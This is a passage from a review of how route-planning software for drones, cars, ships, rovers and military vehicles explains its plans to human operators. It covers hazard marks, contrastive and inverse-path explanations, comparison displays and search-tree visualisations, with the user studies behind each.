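Halilovic and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 computer-generated layouts. In about a fifth of them, some object on the direct route actually mattered. In those cases, 77.5% of the software's top two suggestions were correct on average, compared with 60.6% for a simpler method that ranked objects by how close they were to the direct route. With eight irrelevant objects added to each layout, the figures were 87.7% and 56.9%. So planning again seems to help most in cluttered places, where marking every object would be least useful.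 But the layouts were simple grids with perfect detection, and no people took part.

An object can also affect the score without changing the robot's route. In these tests, crossing a closed door has a cost of 5 and crossing an open one has a cost of 1. If the robot's best route goes through a closed door, opening the door lowers the route's cost by 4, even though the robot takes the same route as before. To find the objects that affect the choice of route, the software has to compare the routes as well as their costs.

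Testing one object at a time can miss causes that work together. If two vans are parked nose to tail, removing either one leaves the lane blocked, so each scores zero even though together they are the only reason the car pulls out. The software could test pairs, but 20 objects make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and each group needs a new plan. In earlier work with Felix Lindner, Halilovic used LIME, a general method that tries many altered versions of a case and fits a simple formula to the results. Some of those versions would leave out both vans, so LIME can give each van part of the credit.

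The camera can't see the road behind the van, so the result of removing the van may also depend on how the planner treats unseen ground. The test works only on objects in the planner's data, so it can't remove a child between the two vans if the software never detected the child.

### When the planner is a neural network

The removal test can work on a learned planner too, if the software can alter the network's input convincingly. A quicker alternative is to calculate how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each input. *Immersive Explainability* (de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a small robot that a neural network steers around furniture. The robot measures distances with a laser scanner. For each direction, the software calculates how much the robot's forward speed would change if the measured distance changed slightly. In a virtual-reality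 scene, objects then get a glowing white outline, thicker for objects with more influence.

It is easy to read too much into these outlines. The calculation covers speed but not steering, so an object that makes the robot swerve without slowing may get a thin outline. The software also rescales the values at every moment so that the strongest influence always gets the full thickness. Even if nothing in the room matters much, one object is outlined as prominently as a real obstacle would be. The calculation also tests the effect of a small change in an object's distance rather than the effect of removing it, so a wall that blocks the way completely could have little influence by this measure if moving it a centimetre would hardly alter the robot's speed.

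Twenty-four people tried the display. They watched the robot move for three seconds, then ranked five objects by their importance to the robot. The researchers compared each ranking with the one from the software's values, using a measure that runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match. People averaged 0.52 with the outlines and 0.42 without. Five objects make ten pairs, so people put an average of about 7.6 pairs in the same order as the software with the outlines and 7.1 without, ignoring ties.

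That is a modest gain, given that the outlines showed people the answers. People who saw no outlines did fairly well by guessing that nearby objects in front of the robot mattered most. The display may therefore be most useful where this guess is wrong, but the averages don't show whether it is.

When de Heuvel and colleagues displayed the laser beams without the outlines, people's ratings of how well they could perceive, understand and predict the robot's behaviour rose from 4.6 to 5.5 out of 7. The outlines alone had the same effect on the ratings. Although people felt better informed with the beams, they did not do significantly better at the ranking task. Neither display significantly changed ratings of trust, and the study did not test whether people could spot a mistake by the robot.

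### Do marks make people more aware, or more trusting?

In most experiments with automated cars, researchers have asked people how they feel about the marks. Mark Colley, then at Ulm University, and his colleagues have run many of these experiments. In the 2021 study of coloured objects, 32 people watched a simulated drive with different displays. The best-rated display coloured both moving objects and traffic signs directly in the view through the windows. Ratings of situation awareness rose from 16.25 with no marks to 19.56 with this display. Trust ratings also rose, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

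Because the simulation had coloured every object perfectly, Colley and colleagues repeated the comparison with 41 people and a real video of a busy town centre, using a detection system that made mistakes. Self-rated awareness rose again, from 16.61 to 21.02, but trust barely changed, from 3.31 to 3.32. The colours flickered where detection was uncertain, and the researchers kept the flicker because it conveyed that uncertainty. One participant wrote that the marks had shown how bad the recognition still was, and that they had trusted the car more without them.

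That is how calibration should work for someone who has been trusting too much. The evidence is weaker for the group as a whole. Participants also rated the car's ability to recognise objects more highly when they saw the flickering marks. The study doesn't show whether they noticed more, because they rated their own awareness, and a person who overlooks a cyclist has no reason to give a lower rating.

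Results were different for predicted and planned paths. In the 2023 study's first experiment, 280 people each watched a simulated drive with one of twelve path designs or with none. No design differed significantly from the plain video in trust, mental workload or overall awareness. In a second experiment, with real footage and 238 people, trust averaged 3.71 out of 5 among those who saw the car's own planned path and 3.41 among those who didn't, but overall awareness did not change. According to the paper's summary, seeing other vehicles' predicted paths made people feel safer, but the reported tests showed no significant difference.

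People who saw the other vehicles' predicted paths also rated the automated car higher for steering, 5.93 out of 7 against 5.51, and for braking and acceleration. Everyone saw the same drive, which Colley and colleagues had recorded while driving the car by hand, so the displayed paths changed only people's opinion of the driving. An operator who reacted the same way would approve more routes, whether the planner was good or bad.

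In *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?*, Colley, Krauß and colleagues (2021) had 20 people try four kinds of display in virtual reality. All four raised trust and perceived safety compared with no display, and they hardly differed from each other. Having a display may have mattered more than what it showed. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) found that people who disliked a display also thought less of the car's abilities, and concluded that there were signs of overtrust.

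Trust can also grow with exposure. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, showed 50 people real driving videos every morning and evening for three days. Colours marked the detected road users, and icons above pedestrians' heads showed whether the software expected them to cross. Trust and perceived safety rose over the three days, even though participants had mixed reactions to inconsistent marks. Familiarity could account for the rise. The study measured only trust, workload and perceived safety, so it can't show whether participants became better at noticing a wrong icon.

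The form of a mark may also matter. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) contrasts two older experiments on showing a car's uncertainty. A simple human-like symbol raised trust in one experiment, while abstract bars lowered it in the other, by Helldin and colleagues (2013). None of these car studies counted how many planning errors people caught, so they don't show whether marks help an operator reject a bad plan.

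### Dangers without a mark

The main objection to marking hazards is that a mark draws the eye away from everything else. In *Target Cuing in Visual Search* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1999), people searched for military targets hidden in terrain while a display pointed out some of them. The cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. On the narrow street, an operator who looks straight at the outlined cyclist may not look at the gap between the vans, where a child is about to step out.

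A missing mark can also mislead. Colley and colleagues assumed that people would think the car had not detected unmarked objects, and their simulation supports this. Although the simulated drive was the same each time, people thought the car was worse at recognising signs when the display coloured only moving objects than when it coloured signs as well.

This is a problem for displays that mark only the hazards that changed the plan. If the pedestrian on the pavement has no outline, the operator can't tell whether the software failed to detect the pedestrian or classified them as irrelevant. Thin outlines for everything detected and thick ones for what changed the plan would distinguish these cases. But they would also add clutter, and some participants in the 2021 study already wanted fewer marks.

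One reply to the objection is that the effect doesn't always appear. In *Augmented Reality Cues and Elderly Driver Hazard Perception*, Schall and colleagues (2013) tested 20 older drivers in a simulator. Marks on roadside hazards helped the drivers detect the ones that were hard to see, and did not interfere with detecting other objects. However, those other objects were harmless, and looking for them was part of the task, so the drivers had a reason to keep searching. The people in the 1999 experiment missed things they did not expect, which is closer to the situation of a child stepping out between two vans.

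Another reply is that designers can choose what to colour. *How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes* reports two studies of hazard perception and situation awareness. Colouring only selected types of object often worked as well as showing a realistic view, and sometimes worked better. Of the driving studies on coloured objects, these two come closest to testing whether people notice danger. Their results still depend on the designers choosing the right types and on the software finding every object of those types.

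Defenders of marking can also argue that it should be judged by the total number of hazards missed, since people miss many without marks. Suppose an operator notices 80 of 100 hazards without marks. If the software marks 95 of the 100, the operator notices 98% of the marked hazards but only 40% of the unmarked ones. The number missed then falls from 20 to about 5.

But the planner already has data on the 95 marked hazards and can avoid them without help. The operator is the only safeguard against the other five, and would miss one of them if nothing were marked but three if the 95 were. These figures are invented, but they show why an experiment should count marked and unmarked hazards separately, since a display could improve the overall score while making the operator worse at spotting the hazards that the planner has no data on.

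Showing the operator the unmarked picture for a moment before the marks appear might reduce the problem, but it would slow the check. A mark can also outline something that isn't there, though in a camera picture the operator can at least see that the outline is empty.

### What remote staff see

Remote staff who help driverless cars depend on the camera view because they can't see the road directly. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, described their work in a 2024 post about what it calls fleet response. The staff watch live pictures from the car's outside cameras and answer questions the car sends, such as which lane a row of traffic cones is meant to close. They can also propose a path, but the car's software stays in control and decides how to use their input.

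A question of this kind directs attention much as an outline does. Someone deciding about cones will look at the cones and may not notice a worker stepping out from behind a truck. The arrangement also relies on the car detecting that it needs help. A planner that steers towards a cyclist by mistake, like the one on the private track, may not send a question.

Remote staff can also receive only limited video, because it uses much of a mobile connection's bandwidth. The research on partly coloured driving scenes addressed this problem, since flat areas of colour need less data than full video. But where coloured shapes replace the video, the remote worker can no longer compare the software's shapes with the street, and an object that the software missed may not appear at all.

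*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a wheeled rover that inspects a nuclear waste store, driving between set points and measuring radiation near steel drums. On the way from point A to point B, its sensors report an obstacle, so it goes to point C instead. When the operator asks why, the rover answers that there is an obstacle between A and B and that it must not collide with obstacles. It could also send the original image of the obstacle for the operator to check.

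To make this possible, all the sensor data pass through the software's decision-making component, which stores them with the conclusions it drew and the plan it chose. The operator therefore sees both the reason for the plan and the raw sensor data behind it. If the image shows a drum lying across the path, the detour makes sense. If it shows a shadow or a loose sheet of plastic, the operator knows that the reasoning was sound but the detection was wrong, and can send the rover back towards B.

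The same software could answer questions about moves that the rover has not made. If an inspector asks why the rover can't go to a point beside a drum, the software tests the instruction without moving the rover, finds the rule that forbids it, and reports that the point is too close to the drum. An inspector could use this before a mission to check that the safety rules work.

Luckcuck and colleagues present this as a template for engineers and had not yet built it. They also warn that too much detail can overload operators and delay their decisions, which is a reason to send one image of one obstacle rather than the whole video. Even a perfect image would answer only part of the operator's question, because it would show why the rover turned away from B but not whether C was the best place to go instead.

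## Showing the routes that were not chosen

People who ask why a vehicle is taking a certain route often have another route in mind. The delivery operator only needs to know why the drone bends north over the rail yard instead of flying straight over the market. An explanation of why one route was chosen over another is called a contrastive explanation.

*Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (Brandão, Canal and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes contrastive explanations from explanations of failure, for when the planner finds no route. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) calls the planner's proposal the "fact" and the other route the "foil". A contrastive explanation can be short because it only has to cover the differences between the two. For example, if two drone flights end at the same landing pad, the explanation can leave the pad out.

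### Where the other route comes from

Some planners score many complete routes before choosing one. The ship planner that Jose and colleagues use tries a set of changes to speed and course, predicts where each would take the ship, and picks the one with the best score. A display can then show a manoeuvre that the planner actually scored and rejected. In *Visualizations for an Explainable Planning Agent*, Chakraborti, Fadnis and colleagues (2017) use a planner that returns several of the best plans so that people can compare them. They argue that end users gain little from seeing how the planner searched, such as in a search tree, and would rather know why one plan is better than the others.

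A* usually has no list of complete routes to show, because it stops once it finds the best route to the goal and leaves most of the others unfinished. The software has to generate a complete alternative afterwards. It can do this by adding a rule, such as "stay away from the rail yard", and planning again. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues studied how people explain the difference in quality between an original plan and one made under an extra rule of this kind.

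The software can also change the planner's priorities. *NEREUS* (Wu, Hwang and Bietz, 2025) describes a prototype for ground staff who guide astronauts on the Moon. The prototype runs A* many times with different penalties for risk, then offers the shortest route, the safest route and a balanced one. Operators can also draw their own route, and the software estimates the astronaut's chance of getting back to base on it.

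Calling a route "rejected" is misleading if the software generated it only for the display. The comparison can still be fair if the software scores both routes on the same map with the same weights. But if the alternative would be chosen under different weights, as in the EasyNav example, the operator should also see that the choice depended on the weights. Otherwise, it looks like a response to something on the ground.

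### What would have to change

*Explaining Path Plan Optimality* (Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni, 2021) starts from the route the user expected. The method solves an inverse shortest-path problem to find the smallest change to the map that would make that route optimal. This change serves as the explanation, since the planner would have chosen the user's route if the map had included it.

Suppose the planner's route to the clinic has two segments, one over houses with a cost of 4 and one over the rail yard with a cost of 5. The operator's straight route has a segment over a park with a cost of 3 and one over the market with a cost of 8. The planner's route has the lower total cost, 9 against 11. If the cost of the market segment falls from 8 to 6, the two routes tie at 9, and any further fall makes the operator's route better.

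The operator can now check whether 8 was right instead of checking the whole map. If the value reflects a market-day crowd and today is Sunday, the correct value might be 3. The straight route would then total 6, and the detour would be unnecessary. If the square is full of people, 8 may be too low, and the operator has a good reason to accept the detour.

But lowering the market's cost is not the only change of this size:

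| Change to the map | Planner's route | Operator's route |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 4 + 5 = 9 | 3 + 8 = 11 |
| **Market falls from 8 to 6** | 4 + 5 = 9 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| **Rail yard rises from 5 to 7** | 4 + 7 = 11 | 3 + 8 = 11 |

An operator who sees the first change will think about the market, and one who sees the second will think about the rail yard, where there is a crane missing from the map. Both answers are correct and equally small, but only the second leads the operator towards the error. The smallest change also does not necessarily correspond to the most likely mistake. A fresh count of people in the market could be accurate to within a few per cent, while month-old data on the rail yard could be badly wrong. Brandão and colleagues penalise every change equally for simplicity and note that the method could be extended. One useful extension would be to penalise changes to old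 or uncertain data less, so that the answer suggests those changes first.

In mathematical terms, the method looks for new segment costs $w'_j$ as close as possible to the old costs $w_j$:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_j |w'_j - w_j| \quad \text{so that the user's route costs no more than any other route}$$

The problem is hard because the user's route must beat every other route. If a third route to the clinic costs 10, raising the rail yard's cost to 7 no longer works, because the third route then beats both others. A real map has too many routes to list, so the faster of the paper's two methods starts by comparing the user's route with only the planner's route. It changes the map so that the user's route beats the planner's, then plans again. If another route wins, the method adds it to the list of routes to beat and repeats, until the user's route comes out best or no change to the map can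 make it best.

Brandão and colleagues tried this on a 3D model of a campus in Barcelona, for an imaginary robot that runs errands. Their map divides the ground into patches, each labelled "easy", weighted 1 per metre, or "hard", weighted 8 per metre. The software counts how many of these labels it has to change. One question was why the robot went around a building, and the answer was that 14 patches on two staircases would have to be easy instead of hard.

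Some routes can't be the best route on any such map. If the planner's route is 10 metres long and the user's is 100, the user's route costs at least 100 even on easy ground, and the planner's costs at most 80 even on hard ground. The software can then suggest a similar route that could be the best and ask whether the user meant that one.

The faster method took 0.4 to 1.6 seconds on ten test questions, which would suit an operator with thirty seconds to decide. Solving the whole problem at once took more than a minute, and an older general-purpose method did not answer the three hardest questions within an hour.

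A bigger difficulty is that a question can have many equally good answers. One of the Barcelona questions had 22, each changing 37 patches. Brandão and colleagues tested whether people should see one answer or all of them. Their 19 participants had at least a year's experience of using or developing planning software. They repeatedly guessed which of two routes was faster, then saw the correct answer with an explanation. Each participant saw two of three kinds of explanation: one of the smallest changes to the map, all of the smallest changes, and only the difference in travel time.

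People who saw a single change typically guessed right 80% of the time, compared with about 65% for the other two groups and 50% for random guessing. Brandão and colleagues suspect that the full set of answers, which could run to 27, overwhelmed people. But a single answer may point to the market when the error is in the rail yard. Grouping the answers by place might help, since the operator would then see two places to check instead of 27 maps.

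Only 12 or 13 people saw each kind of explanation, and all were familiar with planning, so the result may not hold for non-experts. The participants were also learning to predict the planner from a map they had no reason to doubt, and someone could become very good at this without noticing that a staircase is mislabelled.

### Answers in terms of roads

"The cost would have to be 6" is a poor answer for a non-expert, because the number may combine noise, energy use and danger. Alsheeb and Brandão (2023), in *Towards Explainable Road Navigation Systems*, apply the inverse method to things a driver already understands: road closures, one-way streets, congestion and speed limits. They tested it on real map and traffic data for central London. When they asked why the planner had not taken a much straighter route, the explanation was that Endell Street was closed and part of Long Acre was one-way.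 A driver who had just come down Endell Street would know that the closure was out of date.

Users can also ask about a single point, such as "why not past this corner?". They don't have to draw a whole route, but the question is harder for the software to answer because many routes pass any given corner. The software can explain why the fastest route through the point wasn't chosen, but trying other routes through it can give a shorter answer. In one case, a 20-second search found an answer with four changes to the road network instead of 11. Using only the fastest route also failed on 29 of 100 questions that the longer search could answer.

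The shorter answer was not clearer in every respect. One of its reasons for not taking the user's route was that the Strand, a main road, was not closed. This is logically valid, because closing the Strand would remove a faster route, but most drivers would find it baffling. Alsheeb and Brandão did not test the explanations on users, so it is unclear whether the answer with the fewest changes is also the easiest to understand.

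### The Comparator Display

A display can also show several routes side by side and score them on everything the operator might care about. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2* (Perelman, Wright and colleagues, 2020) describes two such tools from the US Army Research Laboratory, built for soldiers who direct unmanned combat vehicles. One of them, the Transparent Route Planner, draws the full route the vehicle will take. The existing interface only drew a line from the start to the destination, so a soldier couldn't tell whether the vehicle would drive through a city's alleys or around the city.

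The second tool, the Comparator Display, has a column for each criterion, such as fuel use, radio signal or avoidance of roadside bombs. Each route has a coloured symbol, which sits higher in a column the better the route does on that criterion. The planner has separate cost maps for obstacles, jammers that block radio signals and possible bombs, with cells three metres square. To plan a route, it adds up the maps the soldier has selected and finds the path with the lowest total. The Comparator then calculates each route's total on every map, including those the planner didn't use. A route planned only to save fuel therefore still gets a score for bombs, so a soldier can see whether saving fuel means more risk from them.

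Ten civilian staff of the laboratory tested the tools separately. In the first task, they saw either the existing interface's line or the full route, and drew the path they expected the vehicle to take. The area between the drawn path and the real one averaged 1,195 grid cells (roughly 1.1 hectares) with the full route shown and 6,866 (roughly 6.2 hectares) without it.

This large difference is weak evidence about understanding, because participants who saw the full route only had to copy it. Perelman and colleagues say the remaining error in that condition is drawing error. The result does show how badly the old line misled people about where the vehicle would go, and an operator can't check a route without seeing it.

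In the second, harder task, participants looked at a map of jammers and possible bombs with one route on it, and had to work out whether the planner had taken into account obstacles alone, jammers, bombs or both kinds of threat. With the Comparator's scores beside the map, nine of the ten participants did better, and performance improved by about 16% on average, short of the project's 25% target. Everyone did 44 trials without the scores first and then the same 44 with them, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

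The tested version also showed only one route at a time. It scored that route against the shortest possible route, and participants found this scale hard to understand. The later version compares several routes directly, which is the main purpose of the display, but the experiment did not test that version.

Neither task asked people to find an error. A soldier could correctly work out that the planner was avoiding bombs and still approve a route over a bomb missing from the map. The Comparator would give that route a good score, because it calculates its totals from the same map that the planner used.

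### Four officers and a ship's avoidance manoeuvre

Jose and colleagues asked people to accept or decline a plan, which is closer to the operator's real job. Their software detects possible collisions at sea and proposes a manoeuvre. The screen shows the proposal in white, the ship's original route in faint red and one alternative in orange. Beside the map, one short sentence explains why the proposal is better than the original route, and another explains why it is better than the alternative. The software describes disadvantages in terms a sailor would use, such as how close another vessel will come or which of the international rules for avoiding collisions applies.

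To write each sentence, the software compares the two manoeuvres on every part of the planner's cost and reports only the part on which the proposal has the greatest advantage. Take these invented costs:

| | Collision risk | Change of course | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposal: turn to starboard** | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| **Alternative: smaller turn** | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The officer reads that the proposal keeps farther from the other vessel, but not that the alternative stays closer to the planned course or that the decision was close. Because the proposal always has the lowest total cost among the candidates, any alternative with a higher total must have a higher cost on at least one part. The software can therefore always cite an advantage of the proposal, even when the proposal is wrong.

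Four experienced marine officers each watched videos of four simulated encounters, which they could pause or rewind. They rated the explanations as useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, and liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the information was enough to make a decision, and their answers suggested that the explanations added to their workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in the first, simple encounter because the path on the map was clear enough. Another thought the explanations could help in complex situations with several ships.

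All four officers accepted the proposals in the first two encounters, and three accepted the one in the fourth. In the third, where two vessels were approaching head-on, three declined. They wanted to contact the other ships and make a different manoeuvre that would break a collision rule. The planner's options did not include contacting other ships, so a comparison of its candidates could not have included what these officers wanted to do.

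One officer said the alternative made it easier to accept the proposal in that third encounter. Either this officer understood the situation better than the other three, or the comparison made a poor proposal look convincing. The study can't show which, because it had no agreed right answers for the encounters and no trials without explanations. Jose and colleagues describe it as exploratory and warn that some of the enthusiasm may have come from novelty.

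The alternatives came from the planner's own candidates, but the researchers chose which type to show for each encounter, such as a turn to port or a lower speed. Three of the four officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves. One officer said slower speeds were not worth showing, because ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision.

### Choosing a naval route from a table

In the ship study, the officers had one proposal to accept or decline. Other software offers several routes and lets the user choose. Uziel (2020), in *AI-Augmented Decision Support Systems*, tested a US Navy tool that offers only Pareto-optimal routes. Shaikh and Goodrich, in *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette*, define these as options for which no other option is better on every objective. One route might use less fuel while another is shorter, and the user decides which matters more.

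Forty students at the Naval Postgraduate School, mostly Marine Corps and Navy personnel, each worked through 60 scenarios with one of three displays. The simplest had a map and a table of figures for each route. The second added a graph of the likelihood of different outcomes, such as levels of fuel use. The third also plotted every route by fuel and distance. The second and third displays also used simulations of the weather and sea conditions.

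People took an average of 30 seconds to choose with the simplest display, 26 with the second and 39 with the richest. The first two times didn't differ significantly, but people were slower with the richest display than with either of the others. They also had the widest pupils when using it, a sign of mental effort, although pupils also respond to screen brightness. They were no more confident with the richest display, since confidence was close to 6 out of 7 with all three.

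People looked mostly at the table, which drew 78% of their glances with the simplest display and 50% with the richest, while the map drew 22% and 6%. They also clicked on the table most, but they had to use it to select a route. The map had little detail, which may be why people looked at it so little. This is still worrying, because someone who checks a route mainly from a column of fuel figures could miss that it crosses a rail yard, which would be obvious on a map.

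People also decided faster when the tool offered fewer routes. They took about 25 seconds on average when it offered only routes with similar fuel use. When it offered the full range, they took 39 seconds and were slightly less confident. Several participants asked for the tool to leave out the less plausible routes. Another suggestion was to show each route as a difference from a standard one, such as "+150 nautical miles", which would turn the table into a contrastive explanation.

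Uziel did not score whether people chose the right route, so the faster displays may not have led to better decisions. *Experimental Validation of a Multi-objective Planning Decision Support System for Ship Routing* (Macesker, Pattipati and colleagues, including Uziel, 2023) reports two experiments with the tool, one of them under varying time pressure. A mix of tables and graphics reduced mental effort, but only when people had enough time. People also gave a lot of weight to some features of the situation that were included in the planner's costs only indirectly. Comparing routes by the planner's costs may therefore leave out what the operator cares about most.

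### How a weak alternative flatters the proposal

Almost any route looks good beside a bad enough alternative. Suppose the planner proposes a 12-minute flight with a 1.6% chance of a crash. It is faster and about half as dangerous as a 15-minute flight with a 3% chance, so an operator who sees that alternative will probably approve the proposal. But compared with a 13-minute flight with a 0.4% chance, it saves one minute and quadruples the risk. Both comparisons are accurate, so the operator's decision may depend on which one the designers chose to display.

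A designer can create this problem unintentionally. In the study by Jose and colleagues, the original route is the course the ship would follow if it did nothing about the other vessel. The software intervenes when there is a reason to leave that course, so even a mediocre manoeuvre could look much safer by comparison. The first version of the Comparator had a similar weakness because it scored each route against the shortest one, which the planner had found without considering jammers or bombs. Even a modest effort to avoid threats could therefore look impressive.

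The later Comparator compares the routes with one another, but its formula lets a bad route inflate the other scores. For each criterion, it works out

$$2 - \frac{\text{this route's cost}}{\text{lowest cost of any route}}$$

and then adds the size of the lowest result to every route's score. Suppose the proposal has a bomb cost of 10 and a decent alternative has a cost of 15. By the published formula, they score 1.5 and 1.0. If a terrible route with a cost of 40 joins them, it scores 0, the proposal rises to 3.0 and the decent alternative rises to 2.5. The proposal's score has doubled although nothing about the route has changed. The decent alternative now also appears almost as good as the proposal, though its bomb cost is still 50% higher. Showing the actual costs beside the scores would prevent this.

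Software can remove the worst comparisons by hiding any route that another route beats on every criterion. This would exclude the 15-minute flight, but it doesn't guarantee a useful alternative. A flight that saves ten seconds and triples the risk can still be Pareto-optimal if no other route is both faster and safer.

Showing the planner's second-best route may not help either. On a fine grid, this is often the best route moved sideways by a single cell, so it crosses the same rail yard and scores almost the same. A useful alternative has to go somewhere different and still be a serious competitor. One rule would be to show the best-scoring route that avoids most of the proposed path, and to list its advantages and disadvantages compared with the proposal.

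Letting operators name the alternative, as most of the marine officers wanted, prevents designers from picking a weak one to compare with the proposed route. It also brings in knowledge that the planner lacks, such as a pilot's experience of a safe corridor. The operator may know a lot about the alternative or almost nothing, and researchers have varied this in convoy experiments. A non-expert may draw a route that compares badly because of one careless corner, and wrongly conclude that the whole idea was bad. The software could guard against this by treating the drawing as a suggestion. If the operator draws a line along the river, the software would first find the best route along the river and then compare it with the proposal.

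## Showing how the planner searched

The delivery operator can learn why the drone crosses the rail yard by comparing its route with a rejected one, but not how the planner found the chosen route. Other displays show the search, including the places the planner examined and the dead ends it reached.

### Explaining a choice and revealing a process

Researchers often use "explainability" to mean giving the reasons for a particular result, and "algorithmic transparency" to mean revealing how the software works. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, a study of air traffic controllers (ATCOs), that software can have one without the other. A warning that two flight paths will converge in five minutes gives controllers a reason without revealing the tool's algorithm. If the tool displayed its whole neural network instead, it would be fully transparent,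 but few controllers would understand it.

*Algorithmic transparency in path planning* (Zou and Borst, 2025) argues for showing operators how the planner searched. An explanation has to address what the operator has misunderstood, so some methods estimate what the operator believes and explain where the planner's model differs. If the estimate is wrong, the explanation may be useless. For example, an operator who is worried about a crane gains little from being told how many minutes the route saves. A display of the whole search doesn't depend on such an estimate, and operators can use it to judge the route for themselves. The pictures also come directly from the search, whereas some explanations of complex software come from a simpler model built afterwards, which may not match the original.

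One objection to showing the search is that it can examine thousands of cells, more than an operator can follow in thirty seconds. The detail may also fail to answer the operator's question, as Chakraborti and colleagues argued.

Someone could understand A* and still not know why the drone's route bends north, because A* follows the same steps whatever the costs on the map. Zou and Borst nevertheless expect that people who understand the process will naturally understand the route, since the process produces it.

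### A search tree on a small grid

A planner like A* records, for each cell it reaches, the previous cell on the path. These links form a search tree that branches from the start to every cell the planner has reached.

Take a grid with three rows and four columns, on which a drone has to fly from B1 to B4. Cells A3 and B3 are blocked. The drone can move up, down, left or right, and each move costs 1. A* ranks the cells by moves made plus estimated moves remaining, and the estimate ignores obstacles. If cells tie, it picks the one with the lowest estimate, then the upper one. The table shows which cell A* reached each cell from:

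| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | From B1 | From B2 | Blocked | Not reached |
| **B** | Start | From B1 | Blocked | Goal, from C4 |
| **C** | From B1 | From B2 | From C2 | From C3 |

From the start, A* reaches A1, B2 and C1. It continues from B2, which has the lowest sum (one move made plus an estimated two remaining). From B2 it reaches A2 and C2, which both have a sum of 5. It tries A2 first, but A3 is blocked, so that branch ends. It then goes back to C2 and continues through C3 and C4 to the goal. To draw the route, the software follows the links backwards from B4 to B1.

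This tree shows an operator that the planner tried going north, met an obstacle and never reached A4. But the tree looks the same whether the crane blocking B3 is still there or left last week. If it has left, the planner has missed a route of only three moves.

Other planners grow their trees at random. A rapidly-exploring random tree, or RRT, picks a random point on the map, finds the nearest point already in the tree, and grows a branch from there towards the new point unless an obstacle is in the way. A version called RRT* also reconnects nearby branches when this makes a path shorter. Informed RRT* does the same, but once it has found a route, it picks new points only inside an ellipse around the start and goal, because any route through a point outside the ellipse would be longer than the one it has. Two runs on the same map usually produce different trees, and often different routes.

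### Six levels of detail

Zou and Borst built a web tool that draws the search trees of more than ten planning algorithms. To avoid showing everything at once, they divided the information into six levels, each of which adds to the one before:

| Level | What the display adds |
|---|---|
| **0** | The final route |
| **1** | The area in which the planner may search |
| **2** | The grid, or the random points, that the planner uses |
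| **3** | The places the planner reached, with the cost of going through each |
| **4** | The search tree |
| **5** | A replay of the search, which the user can step through in either direction |

From level 3, users can click on a place the planner reached and see how much longer a route through it would be. The tool calculates this by adding the length of the known path to that place and the expected length of the path from there to the goal. This can make a dead end look like a good alternative. On the small grid, the same method would give A2 a total of five moves, as many as the planner's route. A real route through A2 takes seven, because the drone has to turn back.

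Drawing all this takes computing time. When Zou and Borst tested A* on maps of cities, computer games and random obstacles, building a separate tree for every step added 7 to 69 times the original search time, depending on the maps and the method. Recording only the new branches at each step added 17 to 25%, and the software could assemble the trees later. An operator could therefore get the route almost at once and ask for the replay only when needed.

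### Testing the levels on non-experts

Zou and Borst tested levels 1 to 5 on 40 staff and students at Delft University of Technology who understood route planning in general but didn't know the algorithms in detail. Each person studied either Informed RRT* or Theta*. Theta* is a relative of A* that isn't limited to moves between neighbouring cells. It joins a cell directly to an earlier point on the path if there is a clear line of sight between them, which makes its routes straighter. Participants could add or remove obstacles and watch the route change.

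Everyone started at level 1 and worked up to level 5, answering the same eight questions at each level. The questions covered, for example, whether the planner always finds the same route, whether that route is the shortest, how the search tree grows, and what the planner's main weakness is. People could also answer that they didn't have enough information. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

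| Level | Theta*: correct | Theta*: confidence | Informed RRT*: correct | Informed RRT*: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 32% | 58.5 | 47% | 57.3 |
| **2** | 42% | 63.2 | 53% | 62.4 |
| **3** | 44% | 66.2 | 57% | 65.3 |
| **4** | 49% | 70.3 | 61% | 69.5 |
| **5** | 54% | 75.2 | 63% | 72.8 |

The Theta* group's average score rose from about 2.6 correct answers out of eight to 4.3, and the Informed RRT* group's rose from 3.8 to 5. Two questions were true-or-false and the other six had four possible answers, so guessing every answer would get 2.5 right on average. The Theta* group's score at level 1 was about what guessing would give, though some of them may have declined to guess.

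The improvement from level 1 to level 5 was statistically significant for both planners. For Theta*, the improvement from level 1 to level 4 was also significant. No increase of a single level made a significant difference. Zou and Borst suggest that the search tree at level 4 is a good compromise between understanding, clutter and computing time, and that designers could drop levels 2 and 3.

Confidence rose with each level whether people's answers were right or wrong. People were generally more confident in their correct answers, so the ratings partly reflected what they knew. But the Theta* group showed signs of overconfidence, with high confidence and low scores.

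### Which pictures misled people

Some of the pictures misled people. In Theta*, the planner examines points at the centres of cells, but the display coloured the whole cell. One of the wrong answers described these points as regions visible from a certain location. At levels 4 and 5, some people who had answered correctly switched to a wrong answer. Zou and Borst suggest marking the centre of the cell instead.

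The grid at level 2 caused a different problem. People seeing it for the first time couldn't understand how Theta*'s routes related to it, because the routes cut across the grid lines. Before they saw the grid, some had assumed from the straight routes that Theta* worked from one obstacle corner to the next.

Level 5 replays the full search and highlights the cell that the planner is working from. With Theta*, this highlight seemed to jump around the map, and some people concluded that the planner was searching at random. The same thing happens on the small grid, where A* goes from A2 to C2, two rows away, because C2 is next in its ranking. Someone who can't see the ranking can't tell this from a random choice. Zou and Borst suggest adding a written or spoken explanation of the rule to the replay.

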